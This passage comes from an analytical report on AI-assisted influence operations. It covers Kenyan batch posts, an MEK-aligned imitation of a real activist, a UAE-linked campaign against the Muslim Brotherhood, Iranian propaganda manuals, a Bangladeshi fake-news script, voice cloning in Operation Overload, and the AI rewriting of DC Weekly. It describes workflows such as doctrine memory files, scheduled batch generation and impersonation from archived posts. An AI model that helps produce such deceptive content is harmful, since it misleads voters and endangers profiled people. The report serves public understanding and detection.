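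In France, the operators created brands that criticized candidates before the 2026 municipal elections and spread claims about the country's "Islamization". Viginum, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, described a network with similar themes that attacked candidates from the left-wing party La France Insoumise in Marseille, Toulouse and Roubaix. The network also ran a conservative nationalist movement alongside a supposed radical Islamist group to inflame public debate. Some of its accounts promoted offline activity, such as putting up posters in Marseille.

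Meta did not name the candidates the network had targeted or mention Viginum's findings. Meta and Viginum may be describing the same operation, but similar targets are not enough to establish this because French elections attract more than one foreign campaign.

### Political posts and retail promotions in Kenya

The Kenyan case was the smallest of the four and the most like ordinary marketing. One person used Claude to produce batches of exactly 50 posts for X and told it to make them look like the spontaneous opinions of ordinary Kenyans. OpenAI had alerted Anthropic to related activity.

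Many of the posts praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a planned increase in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 general election, and targeted the politician Rigathi Gachagua and former president Uhuru Kenyatta.

The person supplied the subject, talking points and hashtags, and sometimes drafts. Claude made the wording more natural and returned 50 posts of the right length, in some cases with a button to copy them all at once. Anthropic concluded that Claude mainly added volume and an appearance of authenticity, because the person had already decided on the message.

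The same person, using the name "Elkins Marketer", advertised retail brands with an identical template. In one job, Claude turned a promotional announcement into posts that read like customers' remarks, with a link in every fifth post. The template required only a topic and some points to make, so switching from promoting a minister to promoting a shop took almost no extra work.

This overlap is the main reason to think someone paid for the political posts. Anthropic noted that agencies in Kenya commonly pay local influencers to promote particular messages. But the person may instead have supported the government and used a tool they knew from work to help it. Anthropic thought the campaign was plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition but found no evidence of government involvement. It did not identify the person or organization responsible.

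Anthropic rated the campaign Category One and wrote that the posts had failed to reach real people. That may slightly overstate the failure, because Anthropic also seems to have found local influencers taking part, and influencers usually have some real followers.

### How the sellers differ from state operators

A state-run operation usually has lasting political goals. Doppelganger's operators have changed their methods and target countries, but they have kept attacking Ukraine and its supporters. The firms' political positions varied much more. LKM's sites took both sides of the same issue, and the network in Israel opposed one government while apparently helping politicians elsewhere. Work for different clients could explain this variation more easily than a single political goal.

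But contradictory messages do not prove a commercial motive. The Internet Research Agency presumably backed both sides in Houston because it wanted conflict. A case from the commercial intelligence trade suggests another reason. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that it linked to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor. The user had built a system for profiling people in Iran and the Gulf, and had Claude write posts for personas both for and against the Iranian government. Anthropic thought the posts might help fake accounts gain the trust of the people they were meant to watch. It also found more than 255 invented accounts but did not believe anyone had used them yet.

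An operation "for hire" may still have a government as its client. A company runs Doppelganger, and private contractors were probably behind the Chinese data center posts and Iran's fake journalists. In the four cases in this section, however, investigators could not establish who the client was, so they could not look to a sponsor's interests to explain the choice of targets.

Anthropic pointed out that hiring a firm lets clients deny responsibility and use methods they couldn't develop themselves. A politician who wants a thousand fake supporters no longer has to find someone who can program them. If a platform or AI lab exposes the firm, the client can hire another, often without public embarrassment.

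Both kinds of operator can buy their materials from other sellers. Meta reported that the freelancers in France and Spain who were probably working for Russians seemed to have bought some of their fake profiles from account farms, which create accounts in bulk for resale. In its chapter on scams, Meta also described about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts from Pakistan that it believed someone was storing for later use. Meta did not connect these accounts to political campaigns, but they show how large the supply of ready-made accounts can be.

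The clearest difference may be what counts as success. The Chinese police official and the Dark Clark operators may have inflated their results, but their superiors presumably wanted dissidents silenced or Ukraine discredited. The Malaysian platform sold the views themselves, so it could fill a customer's order for a million views without reaching any voters.

A politician may knowingly pay for fake views to make a post look popular, because journalists, donors or party colleagues might take the view count seriously. Other customers may believe that the views come from real people, in which case the firm is deceiving its client as well as the public. Anthropic's description of the Malaysian dashboards fits either possibility.

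The Breakout Scale is a poor guide to whether selling influence is profitable. Artificial views do not move a post into a new community, so they do not affect an operation's rating, and operations rated Category One or Two can still make money. The Kenyan marketer may have been paid for every batch of 50 posts, whether or not anyone read them. Low ratings can therefore show the public that an operation had little reach, but they are weak evidence that the firms will stop selling influence.

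## Operations built on stored instructions and automation: four cases reported by Anthropic

The Kenyan marketer used one template to promote both a minister and retail brands, and LKM's software gave Claude the same formatting rules with every article. Four other operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report stored much more reusable material, including political doctrine, operating manuals and a program that requested false stories in batches. They supported an Iranian exile movement, the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the Iranian state and a Bangladeshi political party. Anthropic found all four through its own investigations.

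### Files that a model reads at every session

A language model does not retain earlier conversations on its own, so someone who wants the same style of article every day has to repeat the instructions each time or use software that does it for them. Such software often stores the instructions in a memory file, a text document that it gives the model at the start of each session, without changing the model itself. For example, the editor of a gardening newsletter might keep a file with instructions to write in British English, avoid certain clichés and use only three reference books.

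An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as searching websites, reading messages or sending replies. It can work through many steps toward a goal without a person prompting each one. If the agent has a memory file, a new session can begin with the aims, sources and style rules already in place.

Anthropic found that operators reused files of political doctrine almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. It wrote that operations depend more and more on such files and less on individual prompts, but it published no counts to support this claim.

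The commercial service that Anthropic exposed in 2025 already stored the details of its 100 or so personas as structured data, so that each one stayed consistent across platforms. According to the AI Incident Database, the service also had Claude decide when the accounts should comment, like or share. Some of the 2026 operators also stored the political purpose of the whole operation.

Anthropic pointed out that people producing content under a central setup don't need to coordinate or even know each other, because they all work from the same files. One operator was preparing a course to teach others the workflow.

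### Imitating a real activist

Anthropic linked one operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exile group that opposes the Iranian government, and to its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI). At least four of the people running the operation worked for official NCRI media outlets.

The operators used a shared agent platform named "Viktor". Each workspace had its own memory files, and over time the operators added banned words, approved sources and rules for managing accounts to them. One operator loaded the MEK's founding doctrine as "strategic base data" that others could reuse.

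The operators also used the agent to impersonate a real activist. They copied the activist's personal Telegram account, had Claude read about 8,400 of the activist's posts to learn the writing style, and told it in Persian that it was now that person. It then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts, including people inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realize the account was AI-assisted. Anthropic did not say how the operators reached the contacts or whether the activist found out.

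The Burke Institute's invented analysts had no existing trust to draw on, and few people followed them. An account that impersonates a real person can exploit the trust people already have in that person. A contact who would ignore a stranger might talk openly about politics with someone they thought they knew, and might believe news that person sent. The impersonation accounts sent one fabricated breaking-news headline to more than 30 contacts at the same time.

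The operators also analyzed 51,944 archived messages from these conversations and wrote psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. Separately, they collected material from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political views and arrest history. Anthropic thought the sorting was probably meant to help them tailor messages. If the Iranian authorities obtained the files, they could put people at risk, including people who had never knowingly spoken to the MEK.

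Anthropic wrote in its heading for the case that the operation tried to recruit people inside Iran, but the case study gives no example of anyone who joined.

The operation's public side was more conventional. The operators promoted a ten-point plan by the NCRI's president, Maryam Rajavi, using AI-generated speakers who looked like ordinary Iranians and spoke Persian, and hid that these people were not real. An automated system ran groups of Instagram accounts on coordinated schedules. The first posts avoided naming the MEK so that readers would take them for neutral news. The operators also changed the 2022 protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" to the MEK's version, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom", and spread a fabricated video attacking a member of Iran's former royal family, the Pahlavis.

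Anthropic rated the operation Category Two because the content spread through the NCRI's own outlets and supporting accounts. Anthropic gave no audience figures for the outlets, which include television and shortwave radio, and couldn't confirm how much genuine engagement the supporting accounts had drawn.

### Whether the MEK's leaders were in charge

Anthropic thinks the MEK-aligned operation was probably directed centrally, but it could not verify how much control anyone had. The operators did not share account infrastructure and showed no visible coordination, but they applied the same playbook in every workspace. A committee approved content, and drafts passed from "content correctors" to managers. The operators also referred regularly to the MEK's leadership and repeatedly used the phrase "per our contract".

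Workers who share files can stay on message without contacting each other, so a lack of visible coordination is weaker evidence against central control than it would have been in an older operation. But identical files don't prove there was a chain of command, because anyone with access can copy them. The committee is better evidence, since its members needed the authority to approve or reject other people's work. Anthropic did not say who sat on it.

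The references to a contract could mean that the NCRI's media staff were doing their normal jobs, or that an outside contractor was doing some of the work. Anthropic did not identify the parties to the contract.

### "Deadshot" and the campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood

The second operation was much more centralized, at least in production. A single person used one Claude account to run a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement founded in Egypt in 1928. On a private platform, the person had given Claude a role called "Deadshot". This seems to have been a name for the assistant, since Anthropic does not describe any public account that used it.

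The setup included a master doctrine file that gave the mission as "a coordinated transatlantic and regional operation to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally". Claude received this mission in hundreds of sessions. The person used Claude for five lines of work:

- managing about 300 social media accounts that posed as independent influencers
- creating a front organization that copied the identity of a real Swiss group and published human rights reports written by the state
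- writing testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council
- compiling files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists
- preparing dossiers to discredit UN Special Rapporteurs, independent experts who had criticized the UAE's conduct in Sudan

Anthropic linked the operation to UAE government officials "with high confidence". It reported that the doctrine file listed senior officials as the intended recipients of the work, and that the person had prepared several documents to deliver directly to them. This suggests official involvement, but a contractor hoping to win favor could also write an official's name into a file. Anthropic may have stronger evidence, since it called the operation "UAE-directed", but it published nothing that shows an official giving instructions.

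The 300 accounts are also hard to categorize. Sergie (2026), in *Anthropic flags UAE-linked misuse of AI targeting the Muslim Brotherhood*, describes them as fake. Anthropic called them "inauthentic influencer" accounts and found that the operator had paid for the network, but did not say whether the operator had invented the influencers or paid real people to post. The difference affects the accounts' likely audience, because real influencers usually start with some genuine followers.

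An internal report on the network called its apparent independence its "greatest strategic asset". On June 4, 2026, X accounts posted nearly identical graphics under the hashtag #SudanIslamists, linking the Sudanese branch of the Brotherhood to regional instability. Anyone who saw several of these graphics would have found that independence hard to believe.

Outside research has found similar activity. In *Nobody Talks Like This*, Jones describes about 50 apparently AI-run accounts that focused on Sudan and the Brotherhood but filled most of their feeds with sport, marketing and other generic posts. Real people replied to them, often to accuse them of being bots. No published evidence connects these accounts to Deadshot.

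### Did anyone deliver the UN testimony?

Sudan's army has been at war with the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. UN experts have accused the UAE of supporting the RSF, which the UAE denies, according to Al-Monitor's *Anthropic says UAE-linked AI op targeted UN experts over Sudan* (2026). In early September 2026, shortly before Anthropic published its report, a UN fact-finding mission said that private companies and recruiters operating from countries including the UAE had helped supply the RSF with personnel, weapons and training.

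The UAE can and does answer such accusations openly, in its own name. At the Human Rights Council's 61st session in February 2026, its deputy representative in Geneva used the country's right of reply to reject what she called false and baseless accusations by a party to the war, according to Aletihad's *UAE refutes false accusations made before Human Rights Council* (2026).

The testimony for the next session was meant to hide this. The operator used the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organization and wrote complete speeches for two named people, with instructions that neither speech mention the UAE. Delegates would have heard what seemed to be independent local witnesses. Anthropic named neither this organization nor the "Swiss organization" whose identity the front group copied, so it is unclear whether they were the same. They could be, since many human rights groups that work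 with the UN have offices in Switzerland.

Anthropic's report gives two different accounts of what happened to the speeches. In its list of trends, Anthropic mentioned testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session". In the case study, it wrote only that the operator wanted two people to deliver the speeches, and that Anthropic could not confirm whether any testimony had reached its intended audience.

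The case study's wording is safer to rely on because it is more specific and states the limit of what Anthropic knew. Sergie was similarly cautious, describing the testimony as written "to be used at the UN". Someone may have spoken without Anthropic being able to match the speech to Claude's draft. The UN publishes recordings of Council sessions, so outside researchers could probably check whether the testimony was delivered if they had the speakers' names or the text of the speeches, but Anthropic published neither.

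The UAE's February statement and its denial that it supports the RSF are both about the war and don't address the findings about the Claude account.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to avoid reporting a link to the UAE. The case implicated UAE officials, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, took part in Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in May 2026, according to The Intercept (2026). OpenAI's report on data centers, by contrast, drew criticism because its findings suited OpenAI's business. Anthropic's commercial interest makes it less likely that the company exaggerated the link, but it still needs to publish the evidence.

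Anthropic rated the operation Category Three because it was active on several platforms, and said that a higher rating would need evidence of broad public attention or an effect on policy.

### Manuals and plans for three Iranian institutions

In the Iranian cases, the model helped to write instructions for people. Anthropic removed three accounts and linked each to a different state institution:

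| Institution | What the operators used Claude for |
|---|---|
| Islamic Culture and Communications Organization (ICCO), part of the culture ministry | A nine-part plan for influence abroad and organizational plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral |
| Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi, a province in the northeast | Material for a "cognitive warfare" command room in a seminary in the city of Mashhad |
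| Bina Cultural Observatory, part of the Islamic Propaganda Organization | Messages in the official voice of a spokesperson for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) |

Across the three operations, Claude produced operating manuals, systems of personas, databases of targets and schedules for promoting content. Anthropic wrote that this work would otherwise have required a fully staffed office. The databases listed foreign officials and Iranian opposition figures. Other material attacked Bahá'ís, a religious minority that the Iranian state has long persecuted.

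All three operations tied their work to "explanatory jihad", an existing official doctrine under which Iranian institutions treat producing propaganda as a religious and strategic duty. The operators used Claude to turn that general duty into procedures for each job. The ICCO operator described the role of Iran's cultural attachés abroad as "not to be the narrator, but the director", meaning that Iranian officials would decide on the story and have seemingly independent people tell it.

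Claude could help the Mashhad operation with writing and planning, but the operation still relied on a lot of human labor and already had money and friendly channels. Its leaders ran a "content factory" called Manjanegh, or Catapult, in which dozens of activists across several provinces republished public reports by Iran's security services under personas with no visible link to those services. The operators paid to promote the material on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms, some of them connected to the IRGC, a military force that answers to the Supreme Leader.

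The Bina operator, a director-level official, also relied on the authority of foreign institutions. During the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel, the operation attributed false claims to three American research institutions, CSIS, Brookings and RAND. This took much less work than creating the Burke Institute, because the operators could use the names of respected think tanks instead of founding one. False attributions are also easier to disprove, since readers can check what the institutions published.

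The plans are weak evidence of activity. The operators worked in six languages and planned to reach 20, but the plan doesn't show that they did. Anthropic did not say whether the culture ministry had approved the nine-part plan or whether anyone used the funeral plans. It did find some of the operations' content on channels sympathetic to the IRGC, including on Eitaa, an Iranian messaging service, and gave them a Category Three rating.

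The attribution is firmer than in the UAE case. Anthropic blocks access to Claude from Iran, and the operators hid their location when they registered, but they repeatedly named their cities, employers and jobs in conversation. Their documents carried official footers, and public sources confirmed the roles of the people involved.

### False stories in batches for rural Bangladesh

The Bangladeshi operation was the most automated of the four and had the fewest people. Anthropic traced it to one person in the northern district of Gaibandha who used 29 Claude accounts. Its stories promoted the Awami League, the party that lost power after the 2024 uprising, and accused the party's opponents of being foreign agents or wanting to govern like the Taliban.

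The person ran a program called "fake_news_3.py", which prompted Claude each time for 15 Bengali headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 image descriptions. Claude does not generate images, so Anthropic thought the descriptions probably went to another company's model. The finished text passed through a set of cloud folders, was turned into audio and video, and went into a queue for YouTube. A second program could schedule the videos a month ahead, which a real newsroom couldn't do because it has to wait for events to happen before reporting them.

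Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image descriptions, which all correspond to 100 runs of the program, or an average of three or four for each account. Although the operator had automated most of the process, 300 stories is few compared with LKM's thousands of articles.

The operator wanted to reach rural Awami League supporters who could not read well, so it was essential to convert written articles into speech and video for livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. Instructions called for stories that were "hot and aggressive" and written simply "so even village people understand". The operator also wrote that "no one knows the news is fake", which leaves little doubt that the deception was intentional. It is less certain that viewers were deceived, because the operator had no obvious way to know what they believed.

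Anthropic found matching videos on several channels and profiles focused on Bangladesh. It could not identify the channels that published the full output, and it found no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts it saw. It still rated the operation Category Three because the videos appeared on multiple platforms.

Some of the stories also suited India's interests, but Anthropic found no evidence that any state directed or paid for the work, and no proof that the Awami League was involved. The operation cost so little that one committed supporter, or someone hoping to make money from the videos, could have run it alone without a sponsor.

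### How much ran without people

The table separates the work that people did from the work that software or the model could repeat.

| Operation | What people did | What files, software or the model did |
|---|---|---|
| MEK-aligned | Supplied doctrine and sources; chose whom to imitate; reviewed and approved content | Kept style and source rules across sessions; imitated the activist; scheduled Instagram posts |
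| UAE-directed | Set the mission; chose targets; paid for the accounts | Repeated the mission in hundreds of sessions; drafted testimony, reports and dossiers |
| Iranian institutions | Set policy; ran the content factory; paid for promotion | Drafted manuals and plans; adapted official bulletins into several languages |
| Bangladesh | Chose the party line, audience and tone; set up the programs | Produced fixed batches of stories; moved files; queued videos |

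No model in these cases decided on its own to run a campaign or chose the campaign's political side. The MEK-aligned agent could produce content without a person directing each session, but a committee reviewed material. Anthropic called the Bangladeshi operation "semi-autonomous", but a person had decided in advance what kind of lies to tell and to whom.

It is less clear how closely people supervised these operations from day to day. Once the Bangladeshi program was running, the operator may not have read every story before it went out. The news was invented, so mistakes would have mattered little to the operator. Anthropic does not say whether a person checked each reply in the imitation of the activist, though its phrase "AI-assisted" is consistent with a person being at the keyboard. A committee can approve an article, but it would struggle to keep up with live conversations, in which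 a single strange answer could expose the deception.

The software that generated comments for the Israel-based "Mother-Child" network raises the same issue, because a program that replies to each new post leaves little time for review.

Anthropic could not confirm that automation brought any of the four operations a large audience. Its clearest benefit was saving labor. One person could keep five lines of work going for the UAE campaign, and one person in Gaibandha could supply a steady stream of videos. Anthropic did not measure how long the same work would have taken without Claude, so the savings are plausible but their size is unknown.

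Stored instructions may also make an operation easier to restart. If Anthropic bans an account, the operator may still have the doctrine file and source list and can give them to another model. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, has seen some banned or frustrated users move to open-source models. In one surveillance case, a consultant in Mali used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. The ban did not affect the finished system because it ran on local models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

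The influence operators would probably lose some quality by switching, especially in Persian or Bengali, where smaller models tend to be weaker. Imitations of a particular person's style might suffer more than crude headlines. Anthropic expects the people behind the Bangladeshi operation to try to return to Claude with new accounts, and has built detection based on how their program behaved.

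## Operation Overload: cloned voices and generated video in Google's and Microsoft's reports

Most of the operations above used AI mainly to produce text, but Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that Microsoft calls Storm-1679, works mainly through short videos. Its operators put a real news organization's branding on a false story, then send it to journalists and fact-checkers as well as the public. Some of the videos use what seems to be an AI copy of a real person's voice to fake statements by that person.

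The campaign emerged to support Russia's war in Ukraine and has since taken up other Russian aims, according to Google analysts Sadowski and Wahlstrom (2026) in *The Bear Necessities*. They call it "pro-Russia", which describes the side it takes but doesn't establish who runs it. They also point out that unconnected pro-Russian groups often react to the same events in similar ways, so a false news video in the campaign's usual style may come from someone else.

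### The imitation Tom Cruise

In the summer of 2023, Telegram channels began promoting *Olympics Has Fallen*, a fake Netflix documentary whose title played on the 2013 action film *Olympus Has Fallen*. It attacked the leaders of the International Olympic Committee, and its narrator sounded like Tom Cruise. In June 2024, Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center attributed the documentary to Storm-1679 and reported that AI had generated the voice. The operators had also invented five-star reviews from The New York Times, The Washington Post and the BBC.

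Russia had a plausible motive. Sadowski and Wahlstrom write that the country treats taking part in the Olympics as a matter of national prestige, and that Russian influence operations have targeted the Games when Russia faced bans.

The campaign's later videos about the Paris Games were much simpler. One carried Euronews branding and falsely claimed that Parisians were buying property insurance because they expected terrorist attacks. Like the imitation of Tom Cruise, the logo gave an unknown video-maker the credibility of a familiar name, but a logo is far easier to copy. The operators also impersonated less famous people. In early 2025, their accounts on Bluesky, a newer social network, posed as real political candidates and university employees who had not yet joined it.

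### What CheckFirst and Reset Tech counted

The name Operation Overload comes from CheckFirst, a Finnish company that investigated the campaign with Reset Tech, a nonprofit. In June 2024 they reported that the operators had targeted more than 800 organizations, including newsrooms and fact-checkers. The operators typically asked a target to verify a false story without revealing that they had made it up.

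Targeting fact-checkers can help an influence operation even though they are the people most likely to recognize a fake. Checking the fake takes time away from their other work, and even a correction spreads the story.

The two groups found 230 distinct items, including videos, images and fake websites, between July 2023 and June 2024. They found 587 between September 2024 and May 2025, more than three times as many per month. They attributed the growth largely to cheap or free AI tools that anyone can use. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but the count could also have risen because the researchers had learned where to look.

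They identified one of the tools. Detection software gave a 99% likelihood that Flux, an image generator from the German company Black Forest Labs, had made several of the pictures, including some that supposedly showed Muslim migrants rioting in Berlin and Paris. Such a score depends on how closely a picture resembles the software's training examples, so it does not mean that the software is right 99 times out of 100. The developer's records might show whether Flux made the pictures, but not if the operators privately ran one of its open-weight versions.

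The campaign's reach varied widely by channel. CheckFirst and Reset Tech estimated that the operators had sent up to 170,000 emails to about 240 recipients since September 2024, or roughly 700 each. That volume shows persistence, but not that anyone believed the stories. When the campaign reached TikTok in 2025, videos from 13 accounts drew about three million views, which is a large number for so few accounts even if some of the views were artificial.

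Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, which covers this campaign and several others, found that AI had made influence operations faster and larger but that their content was still low-quality. Low quality may not matter much for an operation that aims to keep fact-checkers busy, because even a crude fake can take an hour to check.

### A real journalist and a false voiceover

One video that CheckFirst and Reset Tech examined used real footage of a French university lecturer talking about a social science prize. It was altered so that she appeared to urge Germans to riot and vote for the far-right party AfD.

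In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a similar method. The operators took part of a real news report featuring a journalist and added a montage of other images, with a false voiceover in what sounded like the journalist's voice. Viewers saw the real person first and would naturally have assumed that the same person was still speaking. Because the false part was a montage, the operators also did not need to match the words to moving lips.

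Google reasonably inferred from how closely the voice matched the original that AI had produced it. An analyst who finds the news organization's own version of the report can compare the two videos to see where the real report stops and the added material begins. This is strong evidence of tampering, and anyone with both videos can check it. If the added narration sounds like the journalist but the journalist did not record it, an AI copy is the most likely explanation, because cloning a voice is now much cheaper than hiring a good impressionist.

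The operators could instead have used an impressionist, spliced words from the journalist's other broadcasts, or chosen a ready-made synthetic voice that happened to sound similar. Software that compares speakers might not help, because it measures resemblance and a good clone should resemble the original. A statement from the journalist would rule out a genuine recording but would not show how the operators made the fake. The best evidence would be the operators' request in the records of the company whose tool they used.

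Google called the voice cloning "suspected" and cited only the close match as evidence. It reported no forensic test and named no tool. In another case in the same report, however, Google had "high confidence" that AI had helped criminals find a software flaw and write code to exploit it. It cited several clues, including unusually thorough explanatory notes in the code and an invented severity score.

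The summary at the top of Google's report is less cautious, presenting Operation Overload as an example of how AI helps operators create a false "digital consensus" by producing deepfakes at scale. But Google did not say how many voices were cloned, and a false report by one journalist does not create the appearance of consensus. The evidence supports a narrower finding, that the campaign probably used voice cloning to improve a tactic it already used.

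### What operators did with Gemini

Google found the journalist's video on the open internet and did not link it to Gemini. It reported separately that influence operators used Gemini mostly for ordinary office work, including research, translation, adapting material to local audiences, drafting articles and writing code.

Operators from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia were producing political satire and other material, some of it for printed posters, to promote particular narratives. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw two main advances. Operators seemed to be getting better at building software for their own work, and more of them were using AI-generated narration on contentious political topics.

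Google had not found the content from Gemini in circulation, and it wrote that none of these attempts had given influence operations "breakthrough capabilities". Not finding the content is weak evidence that nobody used it, because Google's search engine would miss a poster on a wall or a message in a private group, and an operator might have rewritten the text before posting it.

"Breakthrough" is also a high standard, since AI can save an operation a lot of labor, as it probably did for the UAE campaign, without giving it new abilities.

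Google Threat Intelligence Group published its next update on September 8, 2026, and its overall view had barely changed. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google still saw no major leap in influence operations, though AI had made operators more productive at translation, content creation and building personas. Neither Mitchell nor Ynetnews' *Google* reported that Google had since found the material in circulation.

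The September findings were more specific about how operators built personas. Iranian operators had language models write detailed image-generator prompts that specified studio lighting, camera angle and skin texture, according to Ynetnews. This lets someone who knows nothing about photography get a convincing portrait. It may also split the evidence between two developers, as in the Bangladeshi operation.

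The Iranian operators also told models to write as energy-market analysts or experts in psychological warfare, and to use advanced persuasion techniques. Ynetnews describes Iranian influence operations as becoming more sophisticated, which is true of the prompts, but the Burke Institute's elaborate personas showed that a better portrait or a more professional tone is not enough to attract an audience.

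Mitchell reports that Google also said it had not seen interactive AI bots deployed successfully in live influence campaigns. Two days later, Anthropic reported that the MEK-aligned operation had imitated a real activist. The two findings are compatible because Google described only what it had observed, and Anthropic did not show that the imitation had changed anyone's mind.

Google's finding on bots may soon be out of date. By mid-November, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that threat actors, a term that includes hackers and criminals, were increasingly deploying systems of several autonomous agents.

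### Microsoft's count and the appeal of simple edits

In its October 2025 *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft counted more than 200 instances in July 2025 of foreign adversaries using AI to create fake content online. That was more than double the number in July 2024 and more than ten times the number in 2023.

The trend is probably real, since Meta also reported that AI had gone from an occasional tactic to a nearly standard one. The number is harder to interpret because it counts instances. A picture that took seconds to make could count as much as a long video, and the number doesn't measure how many people saw either one. It also can't include all the AI-made propaganda in circulation, since LKM's false news sites alone published about 45 times that many articles, though over a longer period.

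In its earlier reports, Microsoft doubted that the most elaborate fakes worked best. In April 2024, it wrote that real material altered with AI tended to be more effective than wholly synthetic material, and fake audio more effective than fake video. That August, it reported that nearly all the operators it followed had tried to use AI, but many had since gone back to simpler methods, such as basic edits, real footage with a false description, and false claims under a trusted logo.

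A rising count does not contradict this. Operators may use AI more often because it has become cheap, even if it works no better than older methods. They can also combine AI with those methods. The video of the journalist used real footage and a trusted face, and AI probably supplied only the voice. The supposed Tom Cruise documentary was more ambitious but easier to doubt, because a Hollywood star narrating an attack on Olympic officials would have been major news, while a journalist reading the news is unremarkable.

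None of these observations comes from a controlled test. Microsoft's view is based on which fakes spread, and a fake may spread because of its subject or the accounts that share it. To find out whether the cloned voice helped, a researcher could show some viewers the false report with the voice and others the same report with captions, then compare how many in each group believed it.

### Matching faces in Armenia's election

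ANO Dialog's network for the Armenian election also used generated video, but to make invented people more convincing. Besides the Instagram accounts, Meta removed 25 Facebook accounts and 13 Pages. The network promoted the party Strong Armenia and Samvel Karapetyan, a Russian-Armenian billionaire. Meta did not report that either the party or Karapetyan knew about the network.

The operators targeted Armenians in Armenia and abroad, especially those in Germany, France and the United States. The persona Ani suited this strategy because her biography, written in German, placed her between Berlin and Yerevan. Armenians in Germany might have believed her position was similar to theirs, a claim a Russian organization could not have made about itself.

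Meta did not explain how the operators matched the faces in the videos to the profile photos. Many video generators can start from a still image, so an operator can reuse the same portrait for each new video.

A real person's photos and videos would match too, so Meta had to rely on something other than the match to tell that AI had made these. It said forensic analysis could still distinguish generated video in most of the cases it reviewed, but it did not publish an analysis of the Armenian videos. It nonetheless described those videos as AI-generated, without the "likely" it used for Ani.

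As well as inventing people, the network created a supposed local news brand, "Ar Media", and sent users to genuine articles that suited its aims. The articles gave it some of the credibility of established journalism, as the Euronews branding did for Operation Overload, but the network did not have to falsify a report.

The network had roughly 10,400 Instagram followers, and about 9,600 accounts followed at least one of its Pages. A second ANO Dialog network, which targeted Moldova, the United States, Ukraine and several African countries, had 14 Instagram accounts but only about 900 Instagram followers. It combined propaganda with opinion polls that asked leading questions meant to produce favorable statistics.

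The matching videos probably don't explain the difference, because the Burke Institute's personas had them too and attracted very few followers. The Armenian network had an election to talk about and a diaspora interested in it, which may have mattered more. Meta also did not say how many of the followers were real.

The network was also on YouTube. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) lists 24 removed YouTube channels that were linked to Russia and posted content in Armenian and three other languages. The entry does not name an organization, so outsiders cannot tell whether any belonged to ANO Dialog.

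## CopyCop and GoLaxy: operations known mainly from outside researchers

If Operation Overload's operators used a company's online tool to clone the journalist's voice, the company may still have a record of the request. When operators run open-weight models themselves, the developer has no such record.

Most of the public evidence about CopyCop and GoLaxy came from outside the platforms and AI labs. CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, switched from a commercial model to models its operators ran themselves. GoLaxy, a Chinese company that says it uses DeepSeek's models, became widely known when its internal documents leaked.

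### DC Weekly before and after it adopted AI

CopyCop has close technical links to DC Weekly, an older website that posed as an American news outlet. John Mark Dougan, an American who fled to Russia in 2016, ran the site. It mixed ordinary news with fabricated stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. Members of the US Congress repeated one of them, a false claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

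At first the operators filled the site by copying articles from other outlets, often changing little except the name of the source. On September 20, 2023, they began using a language model to rewrite the articles. One article published that day included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

The switch gave researchers an unusually clear before-and-after comparison. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, analyzed 22,889 articles that DC Weekly published between April and November 2023. They had collected a nearly complete record of the site before the BBC and Clemson University exposed it that December.

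After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles per day. The operators had sharply slowed publication in the two months before the switch, so the researchers compared against the busier period before the slowdown to avoid exaggerating the increase.

The articles' topics changed too. The researchers used another model to give each article a confidence score, from 0 to 1, for whether it dealt with a given topic. The table shows the average scores.

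| Topic | June 2023, before AI | October 2023, after AI |
|---|---|---|
| Guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| International news | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |

Hamas's attack on Israel that October could have raised the scores for guns and crime, but both still rose substantially when the researchers controlled for discussion of Israel and Ukraine.

Wack and colleagues also concluded that the site covered a wider range of topics, but their main measure shows only that individual articles mixed more topics. They calculated how evenly each article was spread over 28 topics, and the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.45. A site with one article purely about football and another purely about banking would score zero, even though it covered two subjects.

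The operators also changed their sources, which makes the model's effect hard to isolate. Before the switch, they copied mostly from The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and the Russian outlet RT. Afterward they relied largely on Fox News and Russian state media. Fox's choice of stories might explain some of the new interest in crime. The researchers acknowledged that other things may have changed at the same time, and that the operators may not have intended the shift in topics.

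The model probably helped make the new sources usable, though, because it could translate Russian articles and add a partisan slant to stories that lacked one. The operators also had it score stories for importance, presumably to help choose which to publish.

### Did the articles persuade people?

The researchers then tested the articles on 880 American adults. They randomly selected ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. Participants read an article, then rated how much they agreed with its main claim and how credible the website was.

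Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially above the baseline. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants found the site about equally credible in both periods.

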